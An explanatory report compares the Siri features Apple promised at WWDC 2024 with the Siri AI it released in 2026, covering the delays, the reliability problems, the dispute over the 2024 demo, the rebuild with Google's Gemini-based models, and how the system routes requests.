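# Siri AI's personal context and onscreen awareness compared with Apple's WWDC 2024 promises

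## What Apple promised for Siri in June 2024 and announced in June 2026

Siri is Apple's voice assistant for its phones, tablets, computers, watches and headphones. It dates from 2011, and people have mostly used it for short tasks such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. In June 2024, at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), the yearly event where it shows its coming software, Apple said people were making 1.5 billion voice requests to Siri a day. The podcast network TWiT published a transcript of the 2024 keynote.

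At WWDC on 10 June 2024, Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI models and features in its operating systems. It also previewed a version of Siri that could draw on the owner's messages, email and photos. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant with much the same aims, and released it as a beta in September 2026.

Apple uses the same terms for both versions. Personal context is Siri's ability to find and use facts in the user's data. For example, if a user asks where a friend now lives, Siri looks for the text message in which the friend gave the address. Onscreen awareness is Siri's ability to work out what the user is looking at, so a user with a photo of a beach open can ask "Where is this?" An app action is an operation Siri carries out inside an app, such as sending a photo. Most of Apple's demonstrations combined two or more of these abilities.

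### The 2024 demonstrations

The best-known demonstration was about an airport pickup. An Apple presenter named Kelsey asked, "Siri, when is my mom's flight landing?" Siri had to find the flight details in an email from her mother and check them against live flight tracking. Kelsey then asked about their lunch reservation, which her mother had mentioned in a text and nobody had put in a calendar. Finally, she asked how long it would take to get "there" from the airport, meaning the restaurant in Siri's previous answer. Doing all this by hand would have required a mail app, a messaging app and a map. Leo Laporte, a TWiT host commenting over the stream, liked the demonstration but added, "If this all works. That's the problem."

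Apple (2024) repeated the flight question in its press release of the same day and added another request, "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended." Siri would find and play the episode without the user having to remember whether Jamie had recommended it in a text or an email. The keynote had two more examples. In one, Siri retrieved book recommendations that a friend had sent a while back. In the other, a form asked for the user's driver's licence number, and Siri would find a photo of the licence, read the number and enter it.

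Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave probably the hardest example earlier in the keynote, while describing Apple Intelligence in general. Someone had moved one of his meetings to late afternoon, and he wanted to know whether he could still get to his daughter's play. iClarified's *Live Blog of Apple's WWDC 2024 Keynote* (2024) lists what he said the software would need: who his daughter is, the play details she had sent days before, the time and place of the meeting, and the predicted traffic between his office and the theatre. A mistake about any of these could make the answer wrong.

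In Apple's main example of onscreen awareness, a friend texts his new address, and the user, still looking at the conversation, says, "Add this address to his contact card." Siri has to connect "this address" with the one in the message and "his" with the person who sent it, then edit the right entry in Contacts.

The app actions were more numerous. Apple promised "hundreds of new actions" in its own apps and in other companies' apps, and illustrated them in the release with two requests:

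- "Bring up that article about cicadas from my Reading List" (the Reading List is where Apple's browser, Safari, keeps pages for later).
- "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia."

The barbecue request requires Siri to find the photos by event and date, work out which contact is Malia, and send her the photos. In the keynote, Kelsey showed a longer series of requests. She asked for photos of her friend Stacey in New York in a pink coat, told Siri to "make this photo pop", and then had it add the picture to a note containing Stacey's biography. The last two steps also depended on onscreen awareness, because "this" meant the open photo. Federighi gave simpler examples: files a colleague had shared the week before, photos of particular family members, and a podcast his wife had sent.

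Siri was to work with other companies' apps through App Intents, Apple's framework for describing an app's actions and content to Siri. Kelsey said a user might ask Siri to take a light-trails video in Pro Camera, or to put a summary of meeting notes into an email draft in Superhuman. According to iClarified, Apple also told developers that apps already using SiriKit, an older framework, would benefit from many of the improvements with no extra work.

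### What the wording committed Apple to

Apple gave itself time to deliver nearly all of this. Partway through the Siri segment, Kelsey said that everything she had shown so far would be available as soon as people started using Apple Intelligence. The rest, which included onscreen awareness, the new app actions and personal context, would arrive "over the course of the next year".

In the press release, Apple gives the same period for "some features, software platforms, and additional languages" but does not name Siri. One spoken sentence in the keynote was therefore the clearest public schedule for the new Siri.

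Apple repeatedly used the phrase "will be able to" when describing the new abilities, which committed it to delivering them but set no date. Apple said in the release that onscreen awareness would let Siri work with what users had open "in more apps over time". Here "over time" referred only to the number of apps, so Apple could have started with a few of its own, added others later, and still kept this promise.

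Apple also did not say which version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, would include the later features. It gave a rough number of actions but did not list them. It never said how often Siri would get an answer right, and it offered the requests as examples of what a user "could say", which is weaker than a guarantee that each would work. But the examples were very specific, so it would be a stretch to claim that Apple had kept the promise if Siri could not handle requests of the same type.

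Apple was also less careful in two of the release's picture captions. In one, it wrote that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions", including finding a friend's book recommendations. In the other, it wrote that Siri "is able to" locate details of an upcoming flight. The body text describes these as future abilities, so a reader who looked only at the pictures and captions could reasonably have thought that the features were finished.

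Apple's later updates made the wait sound shorter. In September 2024, Apple (2024) wrote that additional Apple Intelligence features would launch "in the coming months", and it used the phrase again in October. Apple did not promise any Siri features by a specific date in either statement.

The year was therefore Apple's firmest commitment. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), John Gruber of the Apple blog Daring Fireball took it to mean the year that began with WWDC 2024, so he would still have counted a release in iOS 18.5 or even iOS 18.6 as on schedule. A more generous reading would give Apple until the end of 2025, but Apple announced a delay in March 2025 and missed that date too. Apple had hedged enough to have plenty of room on how many apps Siri would cover at first, but very little on when the features would appear.

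### What reached users in iOS 18

The features that Kelsey said would come first did arrive. On 28 October 2024, Apple released the first set of Apple Intelligence features with iOS 18.1, including "a more natural and capable Siri" (Apple, 2024).

Siri could now handle people correcting themselves. In the demonstration, which also appears in Rev's *Apple WWDC 2024 Recap*, Kelsey asked for the weather at Muir Beach, changed it to Muir Woods mid-sentence, and got the forecast for Muir Woods. Siri also became better at follow-up requests. Kelsey then asked it to create an event for a hike "there" at 9 am the next day, and it took the location from her previous request.

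Users could now type to Siri after double-tapping the bottom of the screen, which helps in an office or on a train. They could also ask it for help with Apple's products, even without knowing a feature's name. Kelsey asked how to write a message now and have it go out tomorrow, and Siri gave her the steps for using Send Later in Messages. Siri also had a new look, with a glowing light around the edge of the screen.

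The link to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, also arrived. Apple presented it as a way to answer questions that required broad general knowledge. In an example reported by iClarified, a cook wants menu ideas for freshly caught fish and garden vegetables. Siri determines that ChatGPT might help, asks the user's permission to send the question, and then shows the reply. The user could send a photo the same way, such as one of a bare deck that needed plants.

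These features were useful, but none required Siri to search a user's messages, email or photos. Apple acknowledged the gap in a March 2025 statement, which TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* printed in full. The company listed typing to Siri, product knowledge, a more conversational Siri and the ChatGPT link as done. It described awareness of personal context and the ability to act within and across apps as still in progress. It did not mention onscreen awareness, which had not reached users either.

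### The June 2026 announcement and the September release

In its press release of 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) called Siri AI "an entirely new version of Siri" and did not mention the 2024 preview. But Bonifacic (2026), in *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024*, treated Siri AI as the product Apple had previewed in 2024. Axios (2026), in *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*, also wrote that Apple was finally delivering what it had promised, but that its rivals had meanwhile moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out longer tasks such as writing code or handling office work.

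Personal context, onscreen awareness and app actions all returned in 2026, now running on models that Apple built with Google using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple also added world knowledge, its name for Siri AI's ability to answer general questions itself with current information from the web, and a separate Siri app that keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices. Visual Intelligence, the feature for asking about what a camera or part of the screen shows, expanded to the iPad, the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, and the iPhone's Camera app gained a Siri mode. Siri can now draft and edit text almost anywhere the user types, and in Mail and Messages it can imitate how the user usually writes to each recipient. The newest devices also get more expressive voices and better dictation.

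The keynote again demonstrated Siri on small everyday tasks. In the transcript, Federighi's *Apple WWDC 2026 June 8* (2026), a presenter named Mike asks when the singer Suki Waterhouse is playing in San Francisco, learns that tickets depend on a lottery, and sets a reminder to enter it. Looking at a photo of a rock arch, he asks, "Where is this exactly?", and Siri identifies Natural Bridges State Beach near Santa Cruz. He then asks for "Jeff's new place", an address Jeff had sent him but he had never saved, and gets directions to the arch with a stop at Jeff's. Finally, he finds photos from a weekend in Shasta and has Siri add only those showing three named people to a shared family album.

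Apple filmed these differently from the 2024 examples, or at least wanted viewers to see that they were real. In *Today, Apple Fixed Siri*, the technology writer pogueman (2026) noted that Apple used a split screen showing a phone in the presenter's hand and left in long pauses while Siri worked. That is better evidence of working software than a polished clip, though Apple still picked the requests. The schedule was also firmer. Developers could test most versions of Siri AI on the day of the announcement, whereas in March 2025 Daring Fireball pointed out that the promised features were absent even from the developer betas of iOS 18.4.

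Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27 and its related operating systems, but only on supported devices and not in every region. Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* reported that Apple still labelled it a beta and that it worked only in English at first. According to 9to5Mac, Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. On 26 October, Apple announced that more languages were available.

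The 2026 press release repeats none of the 2024 requests, so some of the closest matches below are loose. Most of the matches come from that release and Mike's demonstrations, and a few come from pogueman's account.

| 2024 promise | Nearest 2026 counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| "When is Mom's flight landing?", from an email plus live flight tracking | A hotel confirmation number from an old email; a concert date from the web | Web answers on almost any subject; no flight-tracking example in the release |
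| The lunch plan in a text, then the drive from the airport | Jeff's address from a message, then directions with a stop there | A route that combines a saved message with a place in a photo |
| Whether a moved meeting clashes with a daughter's play | Whether a backpack in a screenshot will do as a carry-on for next month's flight, as pogueman describes | An image as part of the question |
| Jamie's podcast; a friend's book recommendations | A friend's restaurant recommendation; a film that Robin mentioned | An explicit route into personal context for other companies' apps, through Spotlight, Apple's search system |
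| A licence number read from a photo and typed into a form | The hotel confirmation number | Nothing; no form-filling example in the release |
| "Add this address to his contact card" | Ideas for what to bring to a potluck, prompted by a text on screen, then a recipe saved to Notes | Open-ended questions about the screen, as well as actions |
| The cicada article from the Reading List | No close match; finding other items by description | Nothing specific |
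| Barbecue photos sent to Malia | Shasta photos added to a shared album | Narrowing the results to named people before sharing |
| Stacey's photo found, enhanced and placed in a note | Editing and sharing a set of photos | Work on several photos in one request |
| Files that a colleague shared last week | Three vendors' PDF proposals compared on a Mac, in the account by pogueman | Questions about what the files contain |
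| A video in Pro Camera; a meeting summary in a Superhuman draft | An email drafted from scratch | Drafts in the user's usual style for each recipient, in Mail and Messages |
| General questions passed to ChatGPT with permission (shipped in iOS 18) | Siri's own answers from the web, such as where to see the next solar eclipse | Current information and follow-up questions without a handover to ChatGPT |

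## Why the 2024 version was delayed and rebuilt

Apple delayed the Siri features it previewed in 2024 because the software failed too often. Its engineers spent months improving the first design, decided in spring 2025 that more work would not make it reliable enough, and switched to a second design. In January 2026, Apple announced that it would base its next AI models on Google's.

Most public information about the delay and rebuild comes either from Apple's executives, who had reason to make the story sound orderly, or from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Both groups describe a reliability problem, but they differ on how much of the new Siri worked when Apple showed it in June 2024.

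### The delay of March 2025

*This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) quotes Federighi as saying that Apple had aimed to release the features in December 2024, with spring 2025 as the fallback. By February, Apple was struggling with bugs and had moved the features from April to May, when it planned to release iOS 18.5, according to The Star's *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

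On Friday 7 March 2025, an Apple spokeswoman sent Daring Fireball a statement saying that the personalised Siri would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to release it "in the coming year". She gave no reason. Daring Fireball's Gruber assumed that Apple meant its next yearly round of operating systems, starting with iOS 19 (later named iOS 26). In June, however, *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025) confirmed that the phrase meant 2026. Apple released the feature in September 2026, within the deadline as it had defined it but later than Gruber had assumed.

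Apple rarely announces a delay. Gruber listed a few earlier cases: the white iPhone 4, which came out ten months late; the first AirPods, which slipped from October to December 2016; and AirPower, a charging mat that Apple announced in 2017 and cancelled in 2019. Unlike those products, the personalised Siri was arguably the main selling point of a new iPhone.

Within about a week of the statement, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on a private meeting of the Siri division. Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told his staff that the delays were ugly and embarrassing. He said the situation was worse because Apple had shown the features before finishing them and its marketing department had then promoted them. Walker would not promise a release in the next version of iOS because Apple had other projects with more urgent deadlines. He compared his team to people who had swum a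 record distance of hundreds of miles towards Hawaii but had not reached it.

In the weeks before the statement, Federighi also told other senior executives that the features were not working as advertised. Bloomberg reported that his concerns led to the delay.

Apple then moved responsibility for Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset. 9to5Mac reported that Walker went to an AI search project and later planned to leave the company at the end of October.

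### How often the features worked

At the meeting, Walker said the technology worked properly only up to two-thirds to 80% of the time. He thought his team could raise the rate. He also said Apple's competitors might have released the features in that state "or worse".

At an 80% success rate, people who make many requests of an assistant will often run into failures. For example, if each request has an 80% chance of success regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that five in a row all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

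| Success rate for one request | Five in a row all succeed | Ten in a row all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 13% | 2% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |

On the same assumptions, Kelsey's three airport questions (the flight, the lunch and the drive) would all have worked about half the time if each request had an 80% success rate, and about 30% of the time if the rate was two-thirds. Apple would have needed a success rate of roughly 98% per request for a user to have a 90% chance of making five requests without a failure.

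Siri's failures would probably have clustered around certain kinds of requests. If it was good at finding photos and bad at reading email, results would have been much better than the table suggests for someone who mostly asked about photos, and worse for someone who mostly asked about email. Bloomberg also did not report how Apple measured the rate, which requests it tried, or whether a request with several steps counted once. The table therefore gives a rough sense of the problem but is not a reliable forecast.

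A confident wrong answer is worse than no answer. If Siri says it cannot find the flight, the user loses a few seconds looking it up. Gruber imagined Siri giving a landing time of 4:30 for a plane that lands at 7:30, which would mean a long wait at the airport. If the plane lands at 1:30 instead, the mother waits three hours. A user who knows that one answer in five is wrong, but not which one, has to check the email every time, so there is little point in asking Siri.

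In *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought that failing between a fifth and a third of the time was unacceptable for a consumer product like Siri. He guessed that small models running on a phone were harder to make reliable. He also had a hunch that security concerns had contributed to the delay, but Apple's executives talked about quality.

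### The first architecture and its replacement

In its WWDC keynote in June 2025, Apple said little about Siri except that the new features had not yet met its quality standards. Federighi explained in interviews afterwards that Apple had been working on two versions of Siri's overall software design, which he called V1 and V2.

Apple used V1 for the 2024 demonstrations. V1 had a large language model and a semantic index, a catalogue of the user's content that software can search by meaning, and it used App Intents to carry out actions. If the user asked for a podcast that a friend had sent, V1 was supposed to use the index to find it in the user's messages or email and then play it through an app intent.

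Federighi said the weakness was in how Apple had connected all this to the existing Siri. The Star's *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025), another Bloomberg report, covers an August 2025 staff meeting at which he explained the problem. Apple had tried to merge the system that handled Siri's existing commands, such as setting timers, with one that used large language models. Federighi called this a "hybrid architecture" and said Apple had realised it would not reach the quality the company wanted.

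He did not say exactly where the combination broke down, but mistakes could occur when the software chooses a system for a request or passes work between systems. It has to choose before it has fully worked out what the user wants. "Set a timer for ten minutes" is simple, but "Remind me to leave in time for Mom's flight" needs a search of the user's email and then an ordinary reminder, so one system has to find the right time and pass it to the other. If the user then says "make it half an hour earlier", the request has to reach the system that can identify what "it" refers to.

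V2 was to use a single design for everything Siri did, including the old commands. Federighi described it to Ulanoff as a "deeper end-to-end architecture" that Apple had always meant to build eventually. After WWDC 2024, the team spent months making V1 support more app intents and search better. V1 improved, but Federighi said the limits of its design kept it below the level customers would expect, however much time Apple put in. Apple decided to move to V2 in spring 2025 and announced the delay around the same time.

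Federighi gave Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal a more practical description of the failures. 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation* quotes him as saying that Apple had something working, but that problems appeared "off the beaten path". People can ask Siri anything, and everyone's phone holds different data, so Apple could test only a small share of the possible combinations. 9to5Mac took him to mean that direct questions worked, while indirect ones and follow-ups caused more trouble, which is plausible but not quite what he said. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told Stern that the error rate was "unacceptable", as quoted in Futurism's *Dumb Siri Forever*.

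It is less clear how much of V1 survived. In June 2025, Federighi denied that Apple was starting over and said that V1 was "sort of half" of V2. A year later, in TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), Rockwell said that the first version had been an incremental addition to the original Siri, and that Apple had since rebuilt the assistant from the ground up. Apple's press release also said it was rebuilt from the ground up.

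Both descriptions could be partly true. Siri AI still relies on an index of the user's content and a collection of app actions, so Apple could have kept much of its earlier work on them while replacing the old command system. Each description also served Apple's interests at the time. In 2025 Apple needed to show that it had not wasted a year, and in 2026 it had a new product to sell.

Federighi's account of two versions is probably too simple. In April 2025, Wayne Ma of The Information reported that the Siri team had repeatedly changed its mind about the basic technology. It first considered using a small model on the phone for simple tasks and a large one in the cloud for harder tasks, nicknamed Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse. Siri's leaders then chose one large cloud model for everything, which would have reversed an earlier move to run most of Siri on the device for privacy. More changes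 of direction followed, and some frustrated employees left. If that is right, V1 suffered from indecision as well as poor design.

By June 2025, Apple had V2 running internally, but Federighi said it was not good enough yet. He refused to give a release date until Apple was ready to let people try it. In August, he told employees that the rebuild had given Apple the results it needed, and that the company would now deliver a much bigger upgrade than it had announced.

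### The dispute over the 2024 demonstration

MacRumors' *John Gruber Says 'Something is Rotten' at Apple* (2025) reported on 12 March 2025 that Gruber had published an angry essay about the delay. He was angry partly at himself, because he thought that he should have noticed the problem nine months earlier. Gruber (2025), in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, called the new Siri features vaporware, a word for software that a company announces but does not deliver. He judged how real an announced feature is by what the company lets outsiders see:

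1. The company's own staff demonstrate it in front of journalists.
2. Journalists or other outsiders try it briefly under supervision.
3. Developers and enthusiasts use a beta on their own devices.
4. The company releases it to everyone.

Gruber put the personalised Siri at level 0. After the 2024 keynote, Apple showed small groups of reporters many of its other AI features. Gruber watched an employee use Writing Tools to make an email friendlier and asked whether the result was the same every time. The employee undid the change and ran it again, and a few words came out differently, so he knew the software was live. Apple did not show him the new Siri, and it did not demonstrate it at the iPhone 16 event in September or when it announced the delay. He concluded that the keynote segment was a concept video and presumed that the features could not be demonstrated because they did not work.

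That presumption was too strong, at least for March 2025. At the Siri meeting, Walker showed the software finding his driver's licence number and specific photos of a child, putting content into an email and adding recipients. MacRumors' *Apple's Delayed Personalized Siri Features Are 'Working' to Some Extent* (2025) noted that it had previously been unclear whether the features worked even inside Apple. This demonstration came nine months after the keynote, so it does not settle what Apple had in June 2024.

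Bloomberg reported that Apple had only "a barely working prototype" when it showed the features in June 2024, in what its reporter Mark Gurman called a video mock-up. The Information, as quoted by 9to5Mac, reported that the demonstration surprised members of the Siri team. According to a former employee, they had never seen working versions of the features shown.

Federighi and Joswiak rejected the accusation in their interview with Stern. "We were filming real working software, with a real large language model," Federighi said, and added that the semantic search was real too. Joswiak also denied that the software was "demoware", software that exists only for a demonstration, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025).

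Gruber answered in Daring Fireball's *Apple’s Spin on the Personalized Siri Apple Intelligence Reset* (2025). He rewatched the keynote video and found that it cut from the phone to Kelsey at every step, so no shot showed her asking a question and the answer then appearing. By his account, Apple's internal rules allow edits in a keynote, but the company must be able to film the whole feature in one take. None of the several people he talked to in Apple's software engineering group had seen a version of iOS with the feature before the keynote, and they believed their teams would have had access to one if it existed.

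But Gruber was willing to accept, for the sake of argument, that Apple had "working code" in June 2024. He had heard that Siri's slow responses were one reason for all the cuts. He was also sure that the executives had honestly believed they could release the features during the iOS 18 year.

After that, the two sides mostly disagreed about what "vaporware" means. In March, Gruber had left open the possibility that the features were complete fiction, and Federighi was replying to that charge. In June, Gruber said that vaporware only means something a company has promised and not shipped. By that definition he was right, since Apple had not shipped the features. Tsai (2025), in *Apple’s Spin on AI and iPadOS Multitasking*, similarly argued that the existence of working software did not contradict Gruber, who had chosen level 0 because nobody had seen a live demonstration. Tsai also quotes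 the writer Nick Heer, who saw little difference for users between software that works only for one filmed demonstration and software that hardly works at all. Heer thought Apple wanted its denial on record because it would soon have to answer claims of false advertising.

Bloomberg's description seems the most likely. Federighi and Joswiak should know what Apple filmed, but they had an interest in the answer and offered no evidence that outsiders could check. Anyone can check Gruber's point about the editing, but cuts can hide slow software as well as missing software. The testimony he reports from engineers is suggestive, but Apple is secretive and could have kept a prototype within a small group. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the former employee's claim about the Siri team itself. A slow, unreliable prototype that few people had seen would fit nearly all of this evidence.

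It would also explain how Apple could film real software without having a version ready to release. A film crew knows the question in advance, can prepare the data on the phone, and needs only one good take. If the software succeeded one time in three, and each attempt was independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. 9to5Mac asked how many takes Apple had needed, but only Apple knows. Customers ask questions that nobody has rehearsed. Their email may contain several of their mother's old flights, and Siri has to pick out today's.

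### The agreement with Google and the slips of early 2026

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. Apple would base the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the AI models behind Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In their joint statement (Google, 2026), the companies said Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models, and they promised a more personalised Siri that year. CNBC reported the news before the statement came out, according to Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini*.

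Relying on Google was a big change from 2024, when Apple presented Apple Intelligence as its own technology with ChatGPT as an optional extra. It is not clear when Apple decided it needed Google. V2 was running inside Apple seven months before the announcement, so Apple may well have decided on the new architecture and the new models separately.

Apple had still not named a month for the release. Thurrott's *Apple’s Big Siri Update May Not Be Ready for iOS 26.4*, based on Gurman's reporting, describes an internal plan with two stages: a version of Siri running on Google's model in iOS 26.4, then a full overhaul in iOS 27. On 11 February, Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that Apple had found problems with the first stage in testing and now wanted to spread the features over several updates. Some might move from iOS 26.4, due in March,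 to iOS 26.5 in May, and others to iOS 27 in September.

TechRadar's *Siri will officially become Apple’s biggest-ever embarrassment* (2026) relayed Gurman's view that voice control of actions inside apps and wider use of personal data, both of which people had been waiting for, were the most likely to be delayed. His example of the second was searching old texts for a podcast a friend had shared and playing it immediately, which is very similar to the 2024 request about Jamie's podcast.

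Two days later, Apple told CNBC that it still planned to launch in 2026, as nextpit (2026) noted. Apple had not publicly promised iOS 26.4, so this did not contradict its earlier statements. On 26 March, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) described a Siri overhaul as part of iOS 27.

On 8 June 2026, after the keynote that introduced Siri AI, Federighi, Rockwell and two colleagues explained the system to the press. Daring Fireball's *Craig Federighi Details Apple’s Collaboration With Google for Siri AI* (2026) quotes Federighi as saying that Siri AI uses no part of Google Assistant and none of the models that Google offers its own customers. It also does not use Google Search as its source of knowledge. But TechRadar described a diagram he showed that marked all the new models as jointly developed with Google. Apple's own work was mostly on the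 software around the models.

Apple had filmed that day's keynote demonstrations in single, unedited takes, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple’s WWDC AI Demos Were Real and in Real Time* (2026). Rockwell then demonstrated Siri AI live on stage at the press session, which put it at level 1 on Gruber's scale. The developer beta raised it to level 3. Axios reported that in one of Apple's examples, Siri found and played a podcast that someone had recommended in a message.

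## How Siri AI handles a request

In a June 2026 keynote demonstration, a presenter asked Siri for the World Cup schedule and then had it plan a watch party for a match. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Siri got the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries playing, and found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's messages. It then drafted an invitation with the menu and prepared to send it to a group chat.

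A request like this uses several pieces of software, some on the phone and some possibly on a server. Apple's executives described most of them at the press session after the keynote, and Apple has published papers about its models and servers.

### From speech to answer

TechRadar and 9to5Mac both reported on that session. Put together, their accounts give roughly this order for a spoken request:

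1. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text.
2. The system orchestrator, the software that coordinates everything else, gathers context. It can search the user's content through the Spotlight semantic index and check what is on the screen. It can also look in the App Toolbox, the collection of actions that apps offer.
3. The orchestrator builds a prompt, the text that an AI model will read. This contains the request and the context that seems relevant.
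4. The orchestrator chooses a model, either on the device or on a server.
5. The model writes an answer or selects an action, such as adding an event to the calendar. For questions about current events, it draws on information from Apple's World Knowledge Service.
6. Siri shows the result or reads it aloud.

Apple has not explained how the orchestrator distinguishes easy requests from hard ones. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said only that the goal was to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the shortest wait. In a late 2025 version of its privacy document, Apple wrote that an on-device model analysed whether the device could complete the task.

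The watch party request probably went through these steps several times. The semantic index exists only on the phone, so a server model cannot search someone's messages. If the model needed the information about the cookies, the phone would have to run the search and send back the results. Apple's security guide for its servers seems to allow for this. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the guide's new table of contents in August 2026. One entry describes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that coordinates conversations and tool use over a connection that stays open.

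In a session on using the models in third-party apps, Apple told developers that the on-device model works offline and has no request limit, while the server model needs an internet connection and has a daily limit for each user. The on-device model can read only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Siri may have different limits, but if they are similar, the orchestrator has to choose a few relevant messages because a whole inbox wouldn't fit.

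### The five models

The models belong to the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3. In its paper on them, Apple gives sizes only for the two that run on the user's device.

| Model | Where it runs | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters | General on-device work |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the newest devices | 20 billion parameters, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Expressive voices, better dictation, image understanding |
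| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Not disclosed | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Not disclosed | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Not disclosed | Complex reasoning and tasks that require tools |

Apple writes in its paper that it optimised AFM 3 Cloud Pro for NVIDIA's chips, although Scientific American described the model as built for Apple hardware. The other four models run on Apple's own chips.

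AFM 3 Core Advanced is the most unusual of the five models. To run a model, a device normally has to hold all its parameters (the numbers the model learns in training) in working memory. At four bits each, a common size after compression, 20 billion parameters would fill 10 gigabytes. An iPad or Mac needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory to run this model, so a device with the minimum would have almost nothing left for other apps.

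Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps its photos. Flash has much more room than working memory but is much slower, which rules out the usual way of running part of a model. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which puts most of the parameters in groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Because the next token may need different experts, a phone would have to keep fetching them from flash and would answer very slowly.

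A small part of AFM 3 Core Advanced reads the request and selects a set of experts for the whole prompt. The device copies them into working memory, where they join a large block of "shared experts" that stay active for every request. At four bits per parameter, the active part of the model would take up 0.5 to 2 gigabytes.

Subramanya told the press that the selection stays fixed for the entire request, but Apple wrote in the paper that the model reselects its experts periodically while it generates the answer. Reselecting would help if a long answer changed subject halfway. The number of active parameters depends on the task, and speech and dictation need only 1 billion. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained* (2026) traces the method to Instruction-Following Pruning, a technique Apple's researchers had published a year earlier.

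Apple tested the models mainly by having its own human graders compare responses from the new and old versions. The graders judged whether a response followed instructions and was true, and how well it was presented. For prompts with pictures, they also judged how well the model understood the image. The last column below leaves out prompts on which graders had no preference.

| New model, compared with Apple's previous one | Preferred new | Preferred old | New model's share of preferences |
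|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Core, images | Not given | Not given | Over 61% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 80% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 72% |

AFM 3 Cloud improved the most. When graders scored responses one at a time, its overall satisfaction score was about 36% higher than that of last year's server model. AFM 3 Cloud Pro beat AFM 3 Cloud by about 10% on text and 14% on images. The new voice scored 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87, and it improved more when reading casual text such as messages (4.24, up from 3.82).

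These improvements are real, but Apple compared the models only with its own earlier ones, which set a low standard. It did not report how many prompts or graders it used, and it tested the models rather than Siri as a whole. Siri's problem in 2025 was reliability, and a grader's preference for one paragraph over another cannot show whether Siri now finds the right email.

### What "Gemini-based" means

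Press reports describe Google's part differently. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, wrote that Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. Axios, in *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul* (2026), mentioned a deal to use Google's Gemini models. Wccftech, in *Apple Rebuilds Siri AI With Models Distilled From Google’s Gemini*, stressed that Apple is not using Gemini models on people's devices. Apple's own phrase is "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

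Subramanya gave the most specific account. He said that Apple had trained four of the models (all except AFM 3 Cloud Pro) on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models. Apple's models learned from Gemini's answers, so Wccftech's word "distilled" is fair. A distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability, but it is a separate model, so Google does not have to run anything when someone uses it.

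The origin of AFM 3 Cloud Pro is less clear. Subramanya said its quality was "similar" to that of Google's best Gemini models, as Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) also reported, but he did not explain how the companies made the model. Scientific American repeated a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest model came from a specialised version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Google licensed to Apple for about $1 billion a year. Apple has not confirmed the size, price or origin. If the reported size is right, the model has 60 times as many parameters as AFM 3 Core Advanced.

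That report could still be true even though Federighi said Apple uses none of Google's customer models, since Google could have made a private version of Gemini for Apple. Apple's paper neither confirms nor rules out the report, because it does not identify the "common initial foundation" that all five models shared before Apple specialised them. According to the paper, the models' early training took place on TPUs, a type of chip that Google designs.

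Siri AI is "Gemini-based" in the sense that Apple built its models with Google's technology and trained most of them using Gemini's answers, but Siri does not pass questions to the Gemini chatbot. Stan's description is wrong about the models on the phone. It could be right about AFM 3 Cloud Pro, but the only public evidence for that is the Bloomberg report.

### Private Cloud Compute

When the orchestrator chooses a server model, the request goes to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed in 2024 to protect requests while a server processes them. Apple can encrypt an iMessage so that no server can read it, but an AI model has to read a request to answer it. Ordinary cloud companies promise not to keep or look at the data, but customers cannot verify this.

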